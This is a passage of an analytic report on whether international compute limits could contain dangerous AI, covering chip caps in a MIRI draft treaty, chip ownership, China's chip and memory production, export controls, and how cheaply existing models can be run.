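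### A fixed cap gets cheaper to reach

A cap of 16 H100-equivalents is a fixed number of operations per second, so better chips don't loosen it, but they let people reach it with fewer chips and less money. By the draft's measure, which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, four GB300s come just under the cap. They cost about $170,000 at the price in Epoch AI's figures, compared with $416,000 for 16 H100s at their 2025 price. If speed per dollar keeps rising by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost between about $70,000 and $135,000 in 2030, and many more people could afford the permitted maximum.

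The draft also caps memory, and this limit matters more for gaming cards. Nobody may keep more than 1,280 GB of AI chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, in an unmonitored cluster. Forty RTX 5090s reach that limit. The speed limit would allow 75 of them if it counted 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals, but only 37 if it counted the card's highest rating. A treaty would have to specify which rating counts.

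A single gaming card could also become powerful enough for regulators to monitor. Scher and colleagues want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.2 to 0.4 H100-equivalents, depending on the rating. If gaming cards gain 36 percent in speed per year, as AI chips have, the best one will pass one H100-equivalent between late 2027 and early 2030.

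Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Hardware improvements alone would take a long time to get there. At these rates, they increase the training that a given amount of money buys tenfold in about six to nine years, whereas better algorithms could bring the same gain in one or two. How long a limit would last depends on both trends.

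### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This concentration would help inspectors, who could find most of that computing power by dealing with five companies.

But the computing power outside those companies has grown even as its share has fallen. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that buyers acquired about two and a half times as much computing power in the last quarter of 2025 as in the whole period from January 2023 to March 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running. If the five companies' share applies to everything sold, other owners had about 5.8 million.

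Many of those chips are in large data centres too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists smaller cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and companies based in China among the other owners. Its figures show who owns the chips but not how many are in each building. They count only dedicated AI chips, so they exclude gaming cards, and they also leave out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

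Scher and colleagues argue that a government should not ignore old chips, even if new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not their share of the total. By the figures above, the 300 H100s that could break the draft's training ban in 14 weeks are 0.0015 percent of the 20 million chips sold. An inventory that found 99.99 percent of those chips would still miss 2,000, and a group that gathered the missing chips in one place could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks. The missing chips would be much less dangerous if they were scattered among hundreds of small laboratories.

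It is unclear how large a cluster a government could hide. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a state could probably conceal 5,000 chips if it had them, because AI chips don't look very distinctive. The MIRI draft gives inspectors two years to register every cluster above the cap and leaves single H100s unregistered.

Gaming cards would be even harder to count. Scher and Thiergart warn that training one model across many people's gaming cards would create major problems for inspection and privacy, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice attempts to pool so many cards.

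## How fast is the ability to make advanced chips spreading?

Inspectors would struggle to find every AI chip already sold, but they could count new ones at the factory as long as few factories make them, which is still the case. China has gone furthest in building a production chain that the United States and its allies don't control, and its output is growing from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia.

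That ratio of about 25 to 1 matters in a race between the two countries, but a limit on training depends more on the absolute amount of computing power available. A thousandth of Huawei's output for the year, 880 H100-equivalents, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks at the pace the draft assumes.

### From design to finished chip

A chip starts as a design, which is only data. A factory prints the design one layer at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern or fill it with metal. The factory then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies.

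Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer circuits. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. To make that light, an EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, and mirrors that take months to produce focus it, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Each EUV machine costs about $250 million. The Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker, delivered 44 in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). These numbers are small enough that an inspectorate could track every machine.

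The logic die, which does the arithmetic, also needs fast memory, so a stack of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits right beside it. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the HBM and one or more logic dies on a base with thousands of tiny wires.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, about four years behind; several smaller firms |
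| EUV lithography machines | ASML | A prototype that had made no working chips by December 2025 |
| Logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, at the 7 nm class |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC | A relative strength, with several large firms |

Outside China, the countries that make the most advanced chips are mostly the same as before, and they all depend on machines from ASML. Inside China, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but this doesn't add manufacturing capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for production at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. For now, SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips.

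### Why a machine is not enough

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, ask how much China would gain if it had one. They think engineers could learn a good deal about individual components and some design choices, but not how to keep thousands of interdependent processes within tolerances often smaller than an atom, which ASML and its suppliers learned through years of trial and error. Running the machine also requires spare parts and people who can repair it.

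CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they carry in their heads. Export controls can stop machines at a border and, with more difficulty, drawings, but tacit knowledge moves when people change jobs. The Chinese EUV project that Reuters uncovered relied on former ASML engineers, some of them recently retired, and people familiar with the project said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Recruiting began in 2019, with signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The project also employs about 100 recent graduates to disassemble and reassemble parts of lithography machines while a camera above each desk records how they do it, which is a slow way to turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

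Even experts with a working machine can need many years to reach commercial production. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and says that the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature.

### What SMIC can print

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, with a slightly different pattern each time. The combined lines are finer than one exposure could produce. Each extra exposure takes time and can be misaligned.

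SMIC's best process in volume production is N+3. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found it in the processor of a Huawei phone and classed it as an improved version of SMIC's 7 nm process, not yet equal to 5 nm (TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025)). According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent, and TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030.

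SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, is not public. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects it to be low for AI chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 percent of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. At the same rate of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. (In practice, designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.)

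The formula probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. In Epoch AI's example, this change would raise yield from 18 to 35 percent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so one wafer would produce roughly 25 complete chips instead of seven.

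Estimates of how many wafers China can process conflict. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, says China produces fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, at 7 nm and better, and aims for 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had earlier forecast 60,000 a month in 2026 for SMIC alone.

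The disagreement may not matter much for Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 25 chips per wafer, that takes about 43,000 wafers, and even the lower estimate puts capacity at up to 240,000 a year. Phone chips and Huawei's competitors need wafers too, and the true yield could be much worse than 35 percent, but the capacity is large enough to allow for both. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Lithography Loophole* from the number of machines. They think China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026.

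### Memory is the tighter constraint

Huawei can get more logic dies than it can equip with good memory. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each supply of memory would allow. The last column gives that number in H100-equivalents, based on each chip model's rated speed.

| Memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, slower than HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
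| Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would have made the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s, roughly half a percent of Nvidia's output. The slower memory in the 950PR is a viable alternative, but it holds the chip back when a model generates answers one token at a time, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each token. Training handles many tokens at once, so the 950PR may be more useful for training than its memory speed suggests.

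Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis forecasts 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide to Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Nvidia's chips will also do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be just under a million H100-equivalents, still about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

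Epoch AI also sketches an optimistic case for China in 2030, with about 18 times as many wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia may be making in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia makes now. In that case, a treaty that assumed Chinese factories were too small to matter would be out of date within four years.

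These forecasts rest on Huawei's published plans, which have already changed. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. An earlier launch doesn't create more memory, so it may change the total less than the announcement implies.

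### The EUV prototype

China could escape most of these constraints on logic chips if it had its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The weakest part is the optics, because the team can't get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

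News since then has been about components. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, it produces 15 watts, far too little for commercial use, and is three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, points out that a South Korean firm has also printed a pattern with its own EUV source, and that this means little for commercial production. Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

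*Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, puts Chinese chip technology 10 to 15 years behind because it lacks EUV, and that the head of Zeiss puts the gap in EUV at about 15 years. Both men know the technology better than almost anyone, but they also sell it. Their estimates conflict with the insiders' dates less than they seem to, because the insiders were predicting the first working chips, while a factory needs machines that run day and night at a competitive cost. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype to the first commercial chips. A Chinese team could be faster because it knows that EUV works and what a finished machine looks like, but large-scale production with Chinese EUV machines before the mid-2030s would still be surprising.

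China is much closer to making its own DUV machines. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV, which print through a film of water. Chipmakers are now testing them at 28 nm, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Printing 7 nm chips with repeated exposures requires much more precise alignment. If the machines achieve that precision, China could make more chips the way it does now without buying anything from ASML.

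### More chips, more power, more links

A developer without the newest chips can use a larger number of older ones. Huawei sells the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. It performs about 300 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second and draws nearly four times the power of Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia's system, a rack of 72 GB200 chips, performs about 180 × 10^15, so Huawei's uses somewhat more than twice as much electricity per operation.

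Suppose a group wants to match one such Nvidia rack and train a model with 10^24 operations. The table is based on three assumptions: the rack draws 140 kilowatts, both machines sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Nvidia GB200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 72 | 230 |
| Link from each chip to the others | 900 GB per second | 400 GB per second |
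| Power | 140 kW | 330 kW |
| Time for 10^24 operations | 23 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Electricity used | 540 MWh | 1,270 MWh |
| Cost of electricity | $54,000 | $127,000 |

The extra $73,000 is trivial next to the chips, which would cost millions of dollars. Older technology is therefore hardly an obstacle to a training run of the size the MIRI draft bans, but it matters a great deal for the largest data centres. Matching 100,000 GB200s would take about 320,000 Ascends and 460 megawatts of power instead of 190, which is harder to build and to hide.

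The comparison overstates the Huawei chips' performance because it uses their rated speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, while the ratings imply nearly 80 percent. At 60 percent, the group would need about 300 chips. The chips would also spend more time waiting for one another, because there would be more of them and their links are slower. Huawei's newest systems connect up to 8,192 chips, but connections between distant chips pass through shared parts of the network that can become congested.

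Software is another area where know-how lags behind equipment. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to fix such problems, and Huawei learns what to improve from each attempt.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China in 2018, and put Huawei on a list of restricted buyers in 2019. In 2022 it imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. It partly relaxed them in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more capable version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. CFR's analysis describes the H200 as far better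 for training than any other chip then available in China.

Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which didn't require them to import anything. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Congress is considering further limits in the MATCH Act, which the Senate has attached to its defence bill. According to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), the act would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to China and, in the Senate's version, end servicing of those already there.

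The controls on EUV machines have worked best. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. The controls on chips and memory have worked less well. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s were smuggled, so smuggling may have brought in as much computing power as Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 despite the controls. Chinese firms legally bought some 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the memory rule took effect, and Epoch AI estimates that this stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. It puts smuggled memory at enough for roughly another 150,000 chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026, but calls these figures highly speculative.

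CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) considers older lithography machines the largest gap in the export controls. ASML can still sell China DUV machines based on a 2015 design. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with equipment of that kind, so the controls blocked the best tool but left open a slower and more expensive route.

### Buying time or hastening self-sufficiency?

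The case that controls buy time rests mainly on the size of Huawei's output. One set of controls has left Huawei short of HBM, and another has limited it to half of TSMC's transistor density. Sources inside the Chinese effort told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed it for years. There is also some evidence that the speed gap between individual Western and Chinese chips has started to widen again. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an older analysis, found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and later only three times as fast. Epoch AI's newer comparison gives nearly seven times in 2026 and about 17.5 times in 2027. Some of that increase comes from comparing 4-bit speeds, which Nvidia has improved the most.

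The opposing argument is that controls give Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia or ASML have to buy from local rivals and help them through their early failures, which they would otherwise have little reason to do. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in making this claim, because it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China.

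There is also evidence from sources other than ASML. According to American Affairs, Huawei is at the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies, with some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography, and its founder wants about 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. The timing also fits, since China's drive to recruit chip experts from abroad began a year after the American campaign against EUV sales. But self-sufficiency in chips is one of President Xi Jinping's highest priorities, and he might well have pursued it anyway. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that observers think the shift to domestic chips is now irreversible whatever Washington does. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion for the quarter, 90.8 percent of it from China, but this is weak evidence about advanced chips because the growth its co-chief executive singled out was in power, memory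 and controller chips.

Both arguments can be right, because controls could delay Chinese production by years and still make it more likely that China eventually stops needing foreign equipment. Which effect matters more for a compute limit depends on when the limit has to work. A treaty that began in 2027 would benefit from the delay, since China would have few factories to inspect and would risk losing its foreign parts if it left. But if a treaty had to last into the 2040s, it would be safer if China still depended on ASML. Fouquet favours keeping China a few generations behind over cutting it off completely.

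The MATCH Act would test this within a few years. An estimated 350 of the machines it covers are running in China, and some would presumably begin to fail without ASML's parts and engineers. Chinese firms would then have to learn to maintain them, and ASML would lose track of machines that a future inspectorate would want to find.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chip controls are ultimately meant to slow Chinese AI, but Chinese models are not far behind. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. The gap is longer for cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

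A lag of a few months is shorter than the difference in chip production would suggest. If the compute needed to repeat a capability falls 10× a year, a developer with 1/25 of the leader's compute should need about 1.4 years to catch up (log 25 / log 10). If it falls 3× a year, the same developer should need nearly three years. At the 10× rate, a lag of three to seven months would mean the developer has between a quarter and a little over half of the leader's compute.

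Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips that they have imported, rented or smuggled. A single training run uses a small part of a country's chips, so a company can stay close to the frontier if it concentrates the chips it has. Distillation from American models also shortens the lag, so the lag is a poor guide to what China could do if American companies stopped releasing new models.

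The true gap is probably longer than the measured lag, because American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. A chip shortage may also limit how many people a company can serve, or how many experiments it can run, before it affects test scores. Chips can't explain the whole lag, though. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though no export control applies to Amazon.

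The rule on remote access may help distinguish between these explanations. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to all foreign data centres. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 while distillation continues, rented chips probably explained much of their earlier progress.

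## What if a dangerous model already exists and only has to be run?

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett, a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Compute limits therefore protect much less once a dangerous model exists, because anyone with a copy can skip training, which is the step the limits make difficult.

### Why a few chips are enough

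Producing one token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, because the computer only runs the model forward. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about as many operations as generating 100 trillion would. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need more than 30,000 years to generate that many.

The minimum number of chips needed to run a model usually depends on memory, because the chips have to hold every parameter, including the inactive ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot stores most of the parameters in 4 bits (half a byte) each, and the whole file takes up 1.56 TB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of a program for running models, a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips can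 barely hold it. Eight B300s would cost about $340,000, based on Epoch AI's figures. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour.

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 GB of memory, too little to hold Kimi K3 as Moonshot released it. The draft's memory cap would therefore keep people from running that version on an unmonitored cluster. Compression removes that obstacle by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Unsloth, a company that shrinks open models, offers compressed versions in its guide *Kimi K3*.

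| Version of Kimi K3 | Average bits per parameter | File size | Top-1 accuracy | Fits in 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4.5 | 1,561 GB | Not given | No |
| Unsloth's "2-bit" version | 2.5 | 861 GB | About 90% | Yes |
| Unsloth's "1-bit" version | 1.7 | 594 GB | About 79% | Yes |
| One bit for every parameter | 1 | 350 GB | Unknown | Yes |

Top-1 accuracy is presumably how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. It is hard to infer from this how much ability was lost, because many of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a synonym, but a few bad ones could ruin a long task. Unsloth ran the smallest version at 36 tokens per second on four B200s, the chip before the B300. Four B200s are under both the speed and memory caps in the MIRI draft.

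Compression alone won't fit Kimi K3 on a gaming card, since even at one bit per parameter it would need eleven times the memory of an RTX 5090. But a workstation could keep the parameters in ordinary memory, and a cap on AI chips would not cover that machine. In Unsloth's smallest version, the active parameters come to about 22 GB per token, so a workstation that read them at, say, 200 GB per second could produce at most nine tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads.

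The hardware also stays useful as models improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, which came out in the autumn, as K3 with much more post-training. The file is the same size, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports running it on one machine with eight B300s. Anyone who had the hardware for K3 could download a stronger model three months later and run it without buying anything.

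### Frontier performance on a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models a single gaming card could run were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. Its researchers began by working out how large a model fits:

memory needed = parameters + working memory for the text + overhead

Of the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, they set aside about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead. The remaining memory holds about 40 billion parameters with 4-bit compression. They then took the best open models below that size (or below 28 billion parameters, for the years when the previous card was current), fitted a straight line to their scores over time, and measured how far that line trailed the one for the leading models.

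The average lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on three measures: GPQA-Diamond (a set of hard science questions), MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index. These results partly overlap, because the index included the other two tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer than the test scores suggest, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this.

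The memory allowed for text is also small for models that reason at length. Epoch AI notes that their answers can average 20,000 tokens, which would take about 16 GB of working memory and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. On the other hand, the study left out models that only partly fit on the card, which people can run at a much slower speed.

Epoch AI's later studies cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need data-centre chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these models' average lag since January was four months. There is less evidence on models that fit on one card. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, came within about 11 points of the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index in August. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a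 large open-weight model, by late 2027. That is about 18 months after the talk, which is longer than Epoch AI's range, though Osman calls the forecast conservative.

All these lags measure how long it takes somebody to train a different, smaller model with similar scores. Training the smaller model could break the MIRI draft's limit, as training Qwen 3.8 27B would have if Alibaba used as much text as DeepSeek did. If a dangerous model appeared and governments then enforced that limit, the model's abilities would probably reach home computers more slowly than these studies imply, although people could still compress the original model.

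### The falling price of an answer

Software also lets the same chips do more useful work each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast by calculating what it cost to run whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They then fitted the equation

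log(price of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

where c gives the change in price for a fixed level of performance. (They stretch the performance scale near 0 and 100 percent, where scores can't move much.) They used only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | After removing cheaper hardware |
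|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | Too few models | Not available |

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of competition on profit margins by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips. They then divided the yearly fall in price by 1.43, the yearly improvement in hardware for the same money, which left about 3× a year for better methods. That is the relevant rate for someone with a fixed set of hidden chips, who gains nothing from lower margins or cheaper new hardware. The estimate is not firm, because when they included every open-weight model instead of only those that set a new record for value, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond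 score fell just 1.2× a year, less than hardware alone would explain. They suggest that the developers of the other models were pursuing different goals, such as speed.

Studies of the price per token give much larger figures. Tadepalli cites one that found falls of 9× to 900× a year. Token prices exaggerate the fall because newer models often use far more tokens. If an old model answers a question in 500 tokens at $10 per million, and a new one takes 5,000 tokens at $1 per million, the price per token has fallen tenfold but the answer still costs half a cent. Gundlach and colleagues also had far more models for each test, and their data start too late to capture any unusually fast fall in the technology's first years. But they too found that prices fell faster for stronger models, by about 31× a year for the highest group of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

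A limit on training would probably slow the fall. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the 3× to distillation from ever-better large models. Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by making it smaller and training it for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which a developer already at a legal limit could not use.

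Engineering gains don't have this problem. The vLLM team gave Kimi K3 a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens, which K3 then checks all at once. On 16 GB300s, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second without changing K3 itself.

### Does longer reasoning weaken the limits?

How well a reasoning model performs depends partly on how much computation the user pays for. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

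On one view, letting models reason for longer undermines training thresholds, because a model below the limit could become dangerous if it is allowed to think for long enough. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily take more chips, since a group with 16 chips can do in 100 days what a company with 1,600 does in one, if the group can wait for the result. Barnett accepts that governments might then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

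But Barnett also argues that chip controls would become more effective if a model had to reason on an enormous scale before it became dangerous. Large stocks of chips would then matter more than they do now, because only large clusters could run the model that way, and those would already be monitored under a treaty. The cost of top performance supports this view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3× to 18× a year, even as each fixed level of performance got cheaper. They also cite OpenAI's spending of about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chips are already scarce for legal users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

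Reasoning also helps some skills more than others. Gundlach and colleagues compared the rate of progress with and without adjusting for what each model cost to run. Holding the cost fixed roughly halved the rate on GPQA-Diamond but lowered it by only about 15 percent on the mathematics test, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved the models without making them more expensive to use. If dangerous skills are like mathematics in this respect, the need for a large budget for each answer offers little protection.

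High prices also don't last. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a task that costs $3,000 would cost between $30 and $120 two years later. Developers can speed this up by training a model on answers that took a long time to produce, so that it learns to reach them with less reasoning. The two views therefore fit different periods. A new ability may at first be available only to those with many chips, which gives inspectors some time, and then become cheap enough for a small group.

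### Can governments wait until the model exists?

If a developer trained a dangerous model, its government could order the developer to delete it, but Barnett argues that other countries could not verify the deletion. Developers routinely spread copies of a model over many chips during training and save earlier versions. A file the size of Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in three and a half hours. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded everything the chips did, someone might recover the parameters from physical signals such as the chips' power use, and the developer could do this most easily.

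Inspectors would then have to control every cluster that could run the model, by watching for forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models. Four to eight new chips can run a model like Kimi K3, and Scher and colleagues already expect real difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. Barnett thinks that if the developer or a thief had published the parameters, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using them.

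This argument assumes that a model running on a small cluster can do serious harm, but some models might be dangerous only when they run on a great deal of computation. The table converts three budgets into time on different clusters, at the $2 per H100-hour that Hyperstack charged. It assumes the model fits on the cluster and the work divides evenly among the chips.

| Cost of the harmful task | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
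|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 31 hours | 30 minutes | 18 seconds |
| $1 million | 3.6 years | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| $100 million | 360 years | 5.7 years | 3 weeks |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a real case at the smallest budget, in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These attacks are harmful, though far from catastrophic, and restricting chips would do almost nothing to prevent them.

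Barnett's claim that restraint has to come first is too strong for a task that costs $100 million. Sixteen chips would be useless, and even a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take years to finish the task, so governments could still contain the model by monitoring large data centres. Speeding up AI research might be such a task if the model had to run as thousands of copies for months. The immediate danger would then come from the model's developer, which already has the chips.

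That protection would weaken with time. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed to run the model to a third each year, then after five years the task that takes 16 H100s 360 years would take them about a year and a half. The first estimate of the compute needed could also be far too high, because it would reflect only the ways of using the model that people had tried by then. Governments can measure how much compute a model needs only after someone has trained it, so they could not safely assume in advance that the amount would be large.

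## How many years would a fixed limit last?

Suppose the first dangerous model would take 100 times as much training compute as the law allows, with today's algorithms. At the present pace of research, a fixed limit would last about two to four years. If a treaty slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5× a year, the limit would last about eleven years. The factor of 100 is a guess, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

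### The formula

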